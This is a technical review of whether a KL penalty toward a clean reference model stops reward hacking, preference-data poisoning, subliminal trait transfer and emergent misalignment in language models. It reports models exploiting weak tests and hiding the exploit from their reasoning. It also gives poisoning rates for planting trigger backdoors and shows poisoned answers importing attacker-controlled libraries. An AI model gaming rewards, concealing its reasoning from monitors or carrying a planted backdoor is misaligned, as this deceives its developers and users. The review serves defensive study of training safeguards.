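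Their answer depends on the tail of the reward distribution, meaning how quickly the probability of a score above t falls as t grows. A tail is heavy if this probability falls more slowly than every decaying exponential. They first prove that if the reference distribution of scores is heavy-tailed, then for any M, however large, and any ε > 0, however small, there is another distribution whose average exceeds M and whose KL divergence from the reference is below ε. Another theorem extends this result to language models, using the fact that the reward depends only on the finished text.

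The proof moves a tiny amount of probability to the extreme scores. Suppose scores under the reference exceed t with probability 1/t³, which is a heavy tail.

- Putting 1% of the policy's probability on scores above 1,000 raises the average by at least 10 and costs about 0.15 nats.
- Putting 0.001% on scores above a million also raises the average by at least 10, and costs about 0.0003 nats.

Going further out in the tail achieves the same gain with less and less KL divergence. If the tail were exponential, with probability exp(−t) of a score above t, the first move would gain the same 10 points but require about 10 nats, and going further out would not reduce that amount.

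In the heavy-tailed case, the policy can collect a huge reward by very rarely producing one kind of overrated output and otherwise behaving like the reference. The penalty stays near zero, and the true quality of the outputs stays about where it started. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They don't claim that training has to end there, since many other kinds of policy also score well, and they think it more likely that the KL and the reward both grow. But they expect the problem to be common where developers cap the KL or adjust β to meet a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did.

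Kwa and colleagues also prove that the quality of the best policy grows without bound as β shrinks if the reward is true quality plus an error, the error is independent of the quality, both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, but earlier experiments found that true quality fell as optimization went on, so they think real reward models violate the independence assumption.

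The tests used two open reward models, one built on a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Each scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 short texts from the chat model Llama 7B. The scores for Llama's texts looked approximately normal, as did the smaller reward model's scores for random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

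Random sampling gives little information about extremes, so Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for strings that Starling overrates. The best one they found was so unlikely under Llama that a policy producing it just 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats away from Llama, and would gain less than 0.03 in average reward. As the odds rule implies, making a policy produce outputs that are very unlikely under the reference takes a large KL divergence, and the reward gained here was far too small to justify it. However, they searched only a tiny part of the possible strings, and two reward models are a small sample.

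Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also found that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To create heavy tails, they raised the absolute value of each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and kept its sign, which leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on these scores using GRPO with a KL penalty at β = 1, and used a stronger reward model as an outside judge. As the policy moved away from the reference, the training reward generally kept rising, but the judge's score rose and then collapsed.

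They saw a similar pattern in a second experiment, in which the policy learned to exploit a reward model that overrates certain nonsensical token sequences. The judge's score again rose and then fell. In both experiments, penalties built on a divergence that punishes large probability ratios more severely kept the two scores close together. The judge is another model, not a group of people, and the heavy tails in the first experiment are artificial. But the second experiment shows that training can produce a heavy tail even if sampling from the reference doesn't reveal one.

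This is a serious concern for a poisoned reward model, because an attacker who controls the scores can choose the tail of their distribution. The simplest precaution is to clip the scores to a fixed range. Kwa and colleagues confirm that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but warn that clipping distorts the goal where the extremes matter. Their example is an agent trading stocks, which would have no incentive to account for huge gains or losses if its reward were clipped.

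### Pass/fail rewards escape the theorem but not the odds rule

A pass/fail grader gives no output more than 1, so a policy cannot gain much from a rare output with an enormous score. Moving a small share of the probability to the best possible output raises the average reward by at most that share. By Pinsker's inequality, another standard result, the average reward can rise by at most the square root of half the KL when rewards are between 0 and 1. A policy at 0.01 nats from the reference can therefore gain at most about 0.07, and one at 0.0001 nats at most about 0.007.

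This rules out large gains at almost no distance, but an attacker who wants library B doesn't need large gains. The odds rule depends only on δ/β, and a bounded reward limits δ, but the ratio can still be large when β is small. With rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible bonus is 1, so a poison can multiply the odds of a behavior by at most exp(1/β). At β = 0.1 that is about 22,000, enough to raise a one-in-a-million behavior to 2% and a 1% behavior to 99.6%. At β = 0.05 it is about 485 million, enough to raise the one-in-a-million behavior to 99.8%.

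## Does a penalty toward a clean model keep unwanted traits out in supervised training?

The effect of the penalty is easier to isolate in supervised fine-tuning than in reinforcement learning. The example answers are fixed in advance, so a researcher can train the same model on the same data several times and change only the weight on the penalty. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own training data, so changing the penalty also changes what the policy trains on.

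### The penalty when the examples are fixed

Supervised training minimizes the cross-entropy, which falls as the model gives the example answers a higher probability. There is no reward, so any pressure toward an unwanted trait comes from the examples. With λ for the weight on the penalty, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}$$

A larger λ holds the model closer to the reference, as a larger β does in reinforcement learning. Trainers compute the KL over the whole vocabulary at each token of the example answers, so it has no sampling noise. However, it compares the two models' next-token predictions on the example answers, not on text the trained model would write.

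Some recipes also swap the direction of the KL, averaging the log-ratio over the reference's choices instead of the policy's. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) describes this forward KL as mass-covering and the usual reverse KL as mode-seeking. Raising library B from 0.1% to 50% of programs adds 2.76 nats of reverse KL but only 0.69 nats of forward KL. Dropping a safety check that the reference included in one program out of ten adds 0.11 nats of reverse KL but makes the forward KL infinite. So forward KL is better at preserving good habits and worse at keeping out bad ones that are rare in the reference.

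For a model that can set every probability freely, the forward version has a simple optimum. Write d(y) for the share of examples that continue with token y. Up to a constant, training minimizes −Σ [d(y) + λπ_ref(y)] log π(y), and the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{d(y) + \lambda\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{1+\lambda}$$

This is a weighted average of the examples and the reference. If every example imports B and the reference does so 1% of the time, the trained model imports B 91% of the time at λ = 0.1, 51% at λ = 1 and 10% at λ = 10. The penalty multiplies every change the examples would cause, wanted or unwanted, by the same factor, 1/(1+λ). If an experiment finds that the penalty removes a trait but spares the task, the cause has to be something this formula leaves out, such as side effects of shared weights or the order in which a model learns things.

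### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can acquire an unwanted trait from training examples that seem to have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025 that a student model trained on a teacher model's outputs can pick up the teacher's traits in this way, an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher to love cats, have it continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard any output that contains anything else. They then fine-tune a student on the remaining numbers and ask for its favorite animal, and the student sometimes picks cats.

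*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) demonstrates the effect on seven new tasks and reports that misalignment can also pass to a student this way, and that filtering the data does not stop it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, but it can also pass between different models if the teacher answers a broad range of questions.

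The trait seems to build up through many small training updates. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) scored each number sequence by its log-probability under the biased instruction minus its log-probability under neutral ones. Averaged over the biased teacher's outputs, this score equals the KL divergence between the biased and the neutral teacher, so the average is positive whenever the instruction changes the numbers at all. A single sequence's score barely predicted how one training step on it would move the student, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.27. Over 200 steps, the average score of a group of sequences predicted the student's total movement much better, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.85. A penalty that acts at every step might counter this slow buildup.

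Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tested this on five open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In one setting the biased teachers continued number sequences, and in the other they wrote out reasoning for GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The team removed examples that mentioned the target animal or got the math problem wrong. They then asked the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" and measured the probability that its answer would begin with the target animal. They ran each setup with three random seeds.

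The penalty is a forward KL toward the student's starting checkpoint, with both distributions softened so that less likely tokens count for more. Its weight stays at 1 for the first of three epochs (passes through the data), then falls linearly to zero. The table gives the average change from the starting model, in percentage points.

| Model | Trait, number data: no penalty | Trait, number data: penalty | Trait, reasoning data: no penalty | Trait, reasoning data: penalty | GSM8K accuracy: no penalty | GSM8K accuracy: penalty |
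|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −0.2 | +0.1 | +1.07 | +0.03 | +28.7 | +26.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | +3.4 | +0.1 | +1.03 | −0.11 | +14.9 | +18.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +9.1 | +0.1 | +0.32 | −0.14 | +12.5 | +13.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | +0.8 | +0.3 | +0.86 | +0.32 | +34.8 | +27.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +2.2 | +0.5 | +13.32 | +4.14 | +23.9 | +25.4 |
| Average | +3.0 | +0.2 | +3.32 | +0.85 | +23.0 | +22.2 |

The penalty removed most of the trait and lowered math accuracy by less than one point on average, although Llama lost more than seven points. The results varied a lot. Qwen 3B's preference for eagles rose from 0.45% to 52% after plain training on the number data, but was only 0.5% with the penalty. Gemma's preference for wolves rose from 3% to 57% after plain training on the reasoning data, and still rose to 23% with the penalty. Some preferences fell when the teacher favored the animal, and these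 drops partly offset the increases in the averages.

Preferences also moved when the teacher had no bias. Training on a neutral teacher's reasoning cut Qwen 3B's preference for dogs from 20% to 11%. The higher an animal's initial probability, the more it fluctuated during neutral training, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.87 in the two settings. This makes it harder to spot a planted trait by comparing a model before and after training, because common behaviors drift the most on their own.

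The results provide little evidence about harmful traits, because Yanagisawa and colleagues could not reliably transmit misalignment in this way. Liu and colleagues could, and their students, built on Qwen2.5 7B, gave misaligned answers 29.5% of the time after training on a misaligned teacher's number sequences. Their own method, which limits movement only along one direction associated with the trait, reduced this to 6.4% with almost no loss of task performance. A KL penalty strong enough to match that reduction lowered accuracy on the number task by about 12 points. However, the targeted method requires knowing in advance which trait to look for, and a defender facing an unknown poison lacks that knowledge.

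Subliminal learning may be less of a threat than these experiments suggest. They use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the model and training a small add-on, whose size is called its rank. Nief and colleagues found that the transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation. In one case a student answered "wolf" 50% of the time under the system prompt used in training and 13% of the time with an empty one, against a baseline of 9%. Yanagisawa and colleagues used ranks 8 and 64, so they tested their penalty under conditions that favor the transfer.

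### An early penalty beats a late one

Yanagisawa and colleagues also ran the reasoning experiments with constant penalty weights of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, on three of the models and the three animals that had transferred most strongly to each. Math accuracy recovered as they lowered the weight from 10, and at intermediate weights the penalty blocked much of the trait while preserving most of the accuracy. Lowering the weight further strengthened the trait but added little accuracy. One likely reason is that a student can solve most of the problems without copying its teacher closely.

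The timing of the penalty mattered as well as its size. Applying the full weight in the first epoch and none afterwards gave a better balance between accuracy and suppressing the trait than any constant weight. Applying the full weight only in the last epoch, or raising it gradually from zero, gave a worse balance. Stopping training when the validation loss levelled off, usually near the end of the first epoch, did not prevent the trait.

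They ran a second comparison with a more conspicuous trait, replying in French. GPT-4.1 nano, an OpenAI model, solved GSM8K problems in French, and they trained Qwen 1.5B on its answers. They then asked Qwen 100 questions in English and counted how often it replied in French.

| Schedule of the penalty | Replies in French, averaged over training | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 5.5% | 29.3% |
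| No penalty | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| First epoch only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| First epoch, then decaying to zero | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| Constant | 4.3% | 38.2% |
| Rising from zero | 4.3% | 41.2% |
| Last epoch only | 39.1% | 42.0% |

The 5.5% baseline comes partly from the language detector, which sometimes misclassifies short answers full of numbers. Anyone reading the examples would notice the French, so this experiment tests the penalty, not hidden transfer. Of these experiments, it most closely resembles a planted preference for library B, because the trait appears in every example and doesn't affect whether an answer is correct.

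The French figures are averages over the whole run, which puts a late penalty at a disadvantage. If the penalty applies only in the last epoch, the average includes two epochs of unpenalized French even if the finished model replies in English. The math scores don't have this problem, and they also favor the early penalty. A penalty that rose from zero kept French as low as any schedule did, but it lowered accuracy by 18 points compared with no penalty, while the first-epoch penalty lowered it by less than 3.

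Yanagisawa and colleagues did not find out why an early penalty works better. The students stayed almost free of French for two epochs after the penalty ended, even though every training example was still in French. In Dymetman's three-token example, the result at a small β also depended on where training started.

### Bad advice in one field, bad behavior in others

A trait in the training examples can also spread to subjects the examples never mention. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with hidden security flaws, and the models began giving harmful answers to everyday questions, including suggestions of self-harm. This is called emergent misalignment.

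Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether a KL penalty prevents emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on four datasets of subtly bad answers, one each on code, law, medicine and security, using 5,400 examples for a single epoch. The reference was the original model, which they presume to be aligned. If it had the same unwanted traits, the penalty would have preserved them. After training, they asked the model 24 open-ended questions unrelated to the training subject and 30 held-out questions from it. GPT-4o mini rated each answer out of 100 for alignment and coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

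Averaged over the four datasets, the shares of misaligned answers were as follows.

| Weight on the penalty | Questions on other subjects | Questions on the training subject |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| 0 | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 36.2% |
| 0.03 | 10.7% | 34.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 19.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 4.5% |
| 1.0 | 0.05% | 2.3% |

Each underlying figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little, but the overall pattern is clear. At a weight of 0.1, the penalty prevented about nine tenths of the misbehavior on other subjects but less than half of it on the training subject. The larger Qwen2.5 32B gave a similar result at that weight, with misaligned answers falling from 30% to 3% on other subjects and from 44% to 19% on the training subject.

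The trainers computed the KL penalty only on the training text, yet it suppressed bad behavior on questions far from that text. It is unclear whether it would also do so on prompts that contain a trigger. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe earlier work in which other interventions seemed to remove emergent misalignment but left it hidden behind particular prompts. They did not include the KL penalty in their own search for such triggers.

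Kaczér and colleagues treat high figures in the last column as good, because a company that sells fine-tuning wants its customers' training to take effect. For a defender against poisoning, the same figures measure the damage. The code dataset is the closest match to a hostile import, since each example contains a working program with a hidden flaw. The trained model gave misaligned answers to 52% of the held-out coding questions with no penalty, 50% at a weight of 0.03, 26% at 0.1 and 7% at 0.3, compared with 3% before training. A weight that looks almost sufficient on questions about other subjects can leave half of a directly taught flaw in place.

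### When the penalty is lifted

*Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) studies how well a KL penalty confines misalignment to the subject of the training data. According to a summary by Kaczér and colleagues, the penalty suppresses the spread to other subjects, but a small amount of further training without it is enough for the misalignment to generalize. The proposed explanation is that general misalignment is easier to learn than narrow misalignment because it takes a smaller change to the weights, and that it is also the more stable solution. If so, the penalty protects the model only while it is applied, because ordinary training then moves the model away from the narrow solution.

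In the French experiment, by contrast, the trait stayed away after the penalty ended. The two experiments used different models, traits and penalties, so the difference might have several causes. Bad advice may keep pushing a model toward general misalignment after the penalty ends, while a student that has already learned to solve the problems in English may get less of a push toward French. No experiment here tests this directly. Until one does, dropping the penalty to zero is risky if the poison stays in the data.

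A constraint can also fail while it is still active. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) restrains a small set of internal features linked to misalignment and reduces emergent misalignment by up to 95%. The misalignment returned under prolonged fine-tuning, and the evidence suggests that it did so through other features or layers.

Stopping training early may achieve much of what a penalty does. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and in most cases early stopping avoided it and kept over 90% of task performance. The models usually mastered the task before they became misaligned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026), however, trained one model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, and none gave much better alignment at the same or a lower training loss. Both findings can be right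 because training loss can keep falling long after a model has become good at the task. But early stopping failed against subliminal traits in Yanagisawa and colleagues' experiments, so it can't always replace the penalty.

### The penalty does not know good change from bad

To measure how much the penalty hinders learning, Kaczér and colleagues made up a task called OpSwap, in which arithmetic symbols trade meanings. If + and × are swapped, 4 + 2 equals 8. At a penalty weight of 0.1, the model could not learn any of the three versions with swapped symbols.

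| Task | Before training | Trained without penalty | Trained with penalty (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary arithmetic | 40.8% | 37.0% | 48.2% |
| Swapped symbols, version 1 | 0% | 30.0% | 0% |
| Swapped symbols, version 2 | 1.0% | 34.3% | 1.0% |
| Swapped symbols, version 3 | 0% | 37.7% | 0% |
| Questions in Faroese | 0% | 41.6% | 44.6% |

Under the averaging formula for forward KL, the model would follow the examples about 91% of the time at this weight. The penalty was evidently much stronger in practice. Possible reasons include the single epoch of training and the way the code adds up the penalty over tokens. A weight from one study therefore can't be carried over to another, or compared directly with a β from reinforcement learning.

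The penalty did no harm on the Faroese questions, although the model had answered none of them correctly before training. This may be because the answers are copied from a given text, and the model already copies well. OpSwap, by contrast, contradicts a strong habit. The penalty mainly obstructs tasks that require the model to do the opposite of what it would normally do, and a new task doesn't necessarily require that.

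Kaczér and colleagues also measured how the penalty affects learning in reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5 3B with GRPO on 1,000 GSM8K problems and tested it on 100 others, using three seeds. Accuracy rose from 66% to 91% with no penalty, to 88% at β = 0.1, and to 78% at β = 0.3, but fell to 61% at β = 1. A correct answer earned 3.5 points more than the lowest score for a wrong one, so under the plain objective β = 1 should have allowed an accuracy of around 98%. Shah and colleagues' math experiments showed a similar shortfall. The reward in Kaczér and colleagues' experiment didn't encourage bad behavior, so the experiment doesn't test whether the penalty prevents it.

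Riché and colleagues tested more directly whether the penalty can block unwanted changes while allowing wanted ones. They built nine setups in which the training examples show two traits at once and the model should learn only one. In one setup, the answers are in French, which the trainers want, and give reckless advice about extreme sports, which tends to make a model broadly misaligned. They compared four existing methods with their own, which trains an add-on to absorb the unwanted trait and then discards it. Of the four existing methods, a KL penalty computed on ordinary, unrelated conversations did worst overall, even though the team picked the best of three weights (0.1, 0.03 and 0.01) separately for each setup. The confidence intervals on the averages are wide, and the penalty's ranking might differ with other pairs of traits.

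Riché and colleagues argue that a KL penalty toward a clean model looks better than it is in tests where the model only has to preserve a narrow skill, because the penalty limits all generalization. In their setups the wanted trait also has to generalize, and the penalty holds it back along with the unwanted one. For example, French replies were the contamination in Yanagisawa and colleagues' experiment, so a penalty that prevented them counted as a success, whereas in Riché and colleagues' setup the model was supposed to learn French. The shift in the model's outputs can be the same in both cases, so whoever sets the penalty's weight has to know already which change is wanted.

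## Does the penalty stop bad behavior when the reward in reinforcement learning is flawed or poisoned?

Few experiments have varied the KL penalty while the reward favored harmful behavior. Most of these used a small β, and the model learned the behavior anyway.

### Exploiting the tests, with and without a penalty

Even without an attacker, models often learn reward hacking, which means earning the reward in a way the designers did not intend. In *Preliminary investigation* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) trained models on programming problems whose tests had known weaknesses. The prompt told the model about the weaknesses and asked it not to exploit them. The reward depended on passing the tests, so a program that exploited them earned as much as one that solved the problem. The team kept only problems that the model solved less than 2% of the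 time, so honest attempts seldom earned the reward.

One experiment compared otherwise identical training runs with and without a KL penalty toward the reference model. The runs used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that normally omits this penalty. In the runs with the penalty, β was 0.02, and the penalty made up about 2 to 3% of the total loss. The experiment used three random seeds for Olmo-3-32B and one for Qwen-2.5-32B, both open models with 32 billion parameters.

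The models learned to exploit the tests with and without the KL penalty. The penalty changed the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Without the penalty, Olmo described the exploit in its reasoning before using it in its program. With the penalty, it learned to exploit the tests in all three seeds but left this out of its reasoning. Qwen left the exploit out of its reasoning in about 70% of cases without the penalty and nearly 100% with it.

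The odds rule predicts that such a small penalty would not prevent the exploits. A successful exploit earned 4 points. If a failed program earned nothing, the plain objective at β = 0.02 multiplies the odds of passing by exp(4/0.02) = exp(200). If the reference exploited the tests 1% of the time and never solved a problem honestly, holding the exploits to about a third of all programs would take β = 1, fifty times the value used. At β = 1, Kaczér and colleagues' models ended up worse at math than before training.

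No value of β favors an honest solution over an exploit, because both earn the same reward. In practice the exploits also had an advantage, because the same three worked on every problem, while each problem needed its own honest solution.

### Why the reasoning stopped mentioning the exploit

UK AISI's leading explanation is that the penalty suppresses the part of the reasoning that describes the exploit. The reference model's reasoning is about solving the problem, so words about exploiting the tests add to the KL divergence. If the model can carry out the exploit without writing about it, those words don't increase its reward, and even a small penalty removes them. The measured KL divergence on the reasoning was much lower in the runs where the model concealed the exploit.

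The team also considered that the model may have a strong habit of writing about honest attempts, which could partly explain Qwen's 70%. It may instead have memorized the exploits and no longer need to think about them, but then Olmo's reasoning should have left them out even without the penalty. The team could not rule out that the models work out the exploit without writing it down.

An exploit earns the same reward whether or not the reasoning mentions it. In theory, the best policy under the plain objective, reward minus the KL penalty, therefore keeps the reference model's ratio of mentioned to unmentioned exploits.

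- Suppose the reference mentions the exploit in one attempt in 1,000 and then uses it half the time, and uses it silently in one attempt in 100. Silent exploits are then 20 times as common as open ones, and they stay so at any β above zero.
- If the reference used it silently in only one attempt in 10,000, five out of six exploits would be open, and the penalty would help to keep them open.

The penalty should therefore encourage concealment only in models that can exploit the tests without writing out their reasoning. This ability may be common. When the team tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini on several collections of tasks with known exploits, the models could almost always find the exploit without written reasoning. If an exploit is hard enough to require written reasoning, the team expects the reward to preserve the model's description of the exploit despite the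 penalty, but they did not test this.

Applying the penalty only to the final program, and not to the reasoning, roughly halved the rate of concealment. In the first example above, mentioning the exploit makes the exploiting program 50 times more likely under the reference, which lowers the KL by 3.9 nats. At β = 0.02, this reduces the penalty by only 0.08 points, a weak incentive next to the 4 points for the exploit. It worked much better to subtract half a point whenever a judge model found that the reasoning did not match the program, which made the reasoning almost fully faithful. The team is unsure whether such a reward has side effects, since a model might learn to satisfy the judge without being more open.

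On separate tests of general behavior, the models whose reasoning described the exploits gave misaligned answers about three times as often as the models whose reasoning left them out. The models trained with both the penalty and the reward for faithful reasoning also had the higher rate, so the penalty alone does not explain the lower one. The team suggests that a model that reasons openly about exploiting the tests may absorb the misbehavior more deeply. If so, developers may have to choose between misbehavior that is easy to spot and misbehavior that spreads less.

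Many developers plan to monitor a model's reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but a small KL penalty removed those signs while the exploit continued. For a defender, losing those signs matters as much as the exploit. UK AISI therefore argues that companies claiming not to train on the chain of thought should disclose any KL penalty that covers it.

The team calls the work preliminary and notes that the exploits were easy, though Anthropic's real training environments had contained the same ones. It says the experiments need repeating with larger models and more realistic tasks, and that nobody outside the leading companies knows which of them use a KL penalty. The comparison also covers only one value of β, so it doesn't show what a much stronger penalty would do.

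### Does the penalty restrain strategies or only keep the text natural?

A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base*, includes two opposing views of what the penalty does for safety. The opening post argues that a policy is unlikely to adopt extreme, unforeseen strategies if training changes its probabilities only a little. In the post's example, a model rewarded for carrying an elderly woman out the front door of a burning building will generally not blow up the building to get her out faster, unless similar strategies have worked for it before.

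According to one reply, the penalty mostly acts on individual sentences, so it keeps the text natural but hardly constrains the model's long-term plans. The model could still write fluent paragraphs that lead to blatant reward hacking.

The UK AISI runs fit the reply better, but the outcome was worse than the reply predicted. The model's reasoning stayed close to the reference model's normal style but described something other than the exploit, and the program exploited the tests anyway. Natural-sounding reasoning was therefore not evidence of honest behavior in these runs.

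These runs are not a fair test of the opening post, however, because the prompt described the exploits, so the model did not have to find an unforeseen strategy, and β was small. The post's argument is strongest for strategies the reference model almost never produces. But much of its evidence comes from algorithms such as PPO, which limit the size of each update and not the total change, as the clipping example showed.

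The opening post also concedes that a small change in action probabilities can cause a large change in outcomes, as the import line in the library example shows.

### Poisoned preferences and PPO

Attackers can also corrupt the reward by poisoning preference data, the human comparisons of answers used to train a reward model. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) altered some of the roughly 42,500 comparisons in a public dataset so that the reward model would favor harmful answers whenever the prompt contained a trigger.

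Without poison, a 7-billion-parameter reward model picked the safer of two answers 73% of the time, with or without the trigger. Poisoning just 0.5% of the comparisons lowered its accuracy to 42.5% on prompts with the trigger, but did not lower it on ordinary prompts.

The policy was harder to corrupt. The team trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters using PPO, and the backdoor appeared only when 5% of the comparisons were poisoned. Their objective includes a KL penalty toward the SFT model, but they do not report how its weight β affected the backdoor, so the penalty's role in this resistance is unclear. They adjusted β, along with other settings, to stop the models from producing degenerate text.

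The paper gives other explanations. The attacker cannot choose what the policy writes during reinforcement learning, and human comparisons are so inconsistent that the method already has to tolerate many wrong labels. The reference model was also trained on poisoned data, which was left in the SFT stage for simplicity, though the paper says the attack works without poisoning that stage.

Some of the resistance came from the short training run. With 3% of the comparisons poisoned, one pass of PPO over the data did not install the backdoor, but two passes did, though the backdoor was weaker than with 5% poisoned. If the policy had already settled into its final balance between reward and penalty after the first pass, the second should have changed little.

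Rando and Tramèr found that more poison made the reward model more confident in its wrong choices, which corresponds to a larger bonus δ. The odds rule therefore suggests that, at a fixed β, the penalty might keep a weakly poisoned reward model from moving the policy far, because the bonus would be too small. Testing this would require repeating the runs at several values of β, with a clean reference.

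### Poisoned preferences and DPO

DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and the reference model's probabilities appear in its loss. For a pair in which the data marks answer w as better than answer l, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(w)} - \log\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(l)}$$

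where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Δ is the number of nats by which training has shifted the odds between the two answers away from the reference.

Suppose that a share f of otherwise similar pairs marks a harmful answer as better than a safe one. If the policy can set each probability freely, the average loss is lowest when the odds have shifted toward the harmful answer by

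$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{f}{1-f}$$

This is the odds rule with log(f/(1−f)) in place of the bonus. A negative Δ means a shift toward the safe answer.

| Share of pairs that favor the harmful answer | Δ at β = 0.1 (nats) | Δ at β = 0.5 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −29.4 | −5.9 |
| 25% | −11.0 | −2.2 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 11.0 | 2.2 |
| 95% | 29.4 | 5.9 |

On prompts with a trigger, the attacker supplies every pair, so f is close to 100% and the best Δ grows without limit at any β. A clean reference therefore cannot stop the backdoor, and β only affects how far the policy moves before training ends. Without a trigger, the poisoned pairs are mixed with clean pairs on the same kind of prompt, and they cancel the clean ones only when they make up half the data.

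Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, did vary β. They trained Llama 2 7B using DPO with a trigger in 4% or 5% of the pairs, and the poison had more effect at lower values of β and with more epochs. Both results fit the formula. The loss on a pair nearly vanishes once βΔ reaches 3, which takes a Δ of 30 nats at β = 0.1 but only 6 at β = 0.5, so training stops pushing the policy sooner when β is larger. The comparison measures only the effect of the poison, so it doesn't show how much a larger β also weakened the harmlessness training from the clean pairs.

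Their other experiments used β = 0.1. Poisoning a random 4 to 5% of the pairs was enough to plant a backdoor, about the same share as in Rando and Tramèr's PPO runs. An attacker who could pick the most influential pairs needed only 0.5%, based on GPT-4's ratings of Llama 2's answers. The advantage of selecting pairs was less clear for other models. On Mistral 7B after five epochs, the effect measured with a clean reward model was 1.62 for 0.5% selected poison and 3.57 for 5% random poison.

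Without a trigger, an attacker who selected which pairs to poison still had to poison 25% of the data to have the same effect as poisoning a random 50%. Pathmanathan and colleagues consider this impractical for a real attacker. The result fits the earlier calculation that a penalty works much better against scattered corruption than against a backdoor.

Later work shows that a clean reference in the loss does not reliably protect against poisoning. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 22 models, mainly with DPO, and left the SFT stage clean. In one set of experiments, they poisoned 3% of the preference pairs so that the model would mention a certain brand or political topic when a trigger was present. This resembles a planted preference for library B, because an answer can mention a brand and still be useful.

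On prompts with the trigger, poisoned models mentioned the target more often than models trained on clean data did. Averaged over four targets, the increase ranged from less than 1 percentage point for Yi-1.5-9B to 82 points for Qwen-1.5-14B. It also varied by target. For Llama 2 7B, the increase was 4 points when the target was Tesla and 96 points when it was Trump. A β that resists poison in one test may therefore fail with another model or target.

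On prompts without the trigger, most of the poisoned models stayed within 2 percentage points of a clean model, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor. Fu and colleagues also found that the effect extended to triggers absent from the poisoned data.

### Poison in training on verifiable rewards

When a program checks the answers, there is no reward model to corrupt, but an attacker may still tamper with the policy's training data. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, studied GRPO training in which several participants exchange answers and all train on the combined set. They poisoned a quarter of the answers with a phrase that did not affect the score. Without a KL penalty, the honest participants' Qwen2.5 1.5B models included the phrase in almost every answer after about 40 iterations.

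They repeated this experiment with the penalty at β = 0.01 and β = 0.1 and concluded that it provided "minimal defense" and, when nobody was attacking, only harmed learning. In a separate experiment closer to the library example, the poisoned answers imported a library that the attacker could control, and more than half of the honest models' programs came to import it too. They did not test the penalty in that case.

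Under the plain objective, even a small β should have kept the phrase rare, because it was very unlikely under the reference and earned no bonus. One difference here is that the phrase appeared in other participants' answers, so the policy never had to produce it by chance.

The way GRPO usually applies the penalty also limits its strength. The usual estimate of the KL at a token is ρ − 1 − ln ρ, where ρ is the reference's probability of the token divided by the policy's. Its derivative with respect to the logarithm of the policy's probability is 1 − ρ, which never exceeds 1. The penalty therefore pushes a sampled token's probability down with a strength of at most β, however unlikely the token is under the reference. If only the three poisoned answers in a group of twelve are correct, GRPO gives each an advantage of 1.73 and pushes every token in them up with that strength. At β = 0.1, the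 penalty's downward push is at most 0.1, about a seventeenth as strong.

If the code instead subtracted the log-ratio from the reward, a phrase with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model would have a log-ratio of about 14 nats once the policy always used it. At β = 0.1, that would subtract 1.4 points, more than a correct answer earns. So the experiment is strong evidence against GRPO's usual penalty at these values of β, provided the code used that penalty, and weaker evidence against KL penalties in general.

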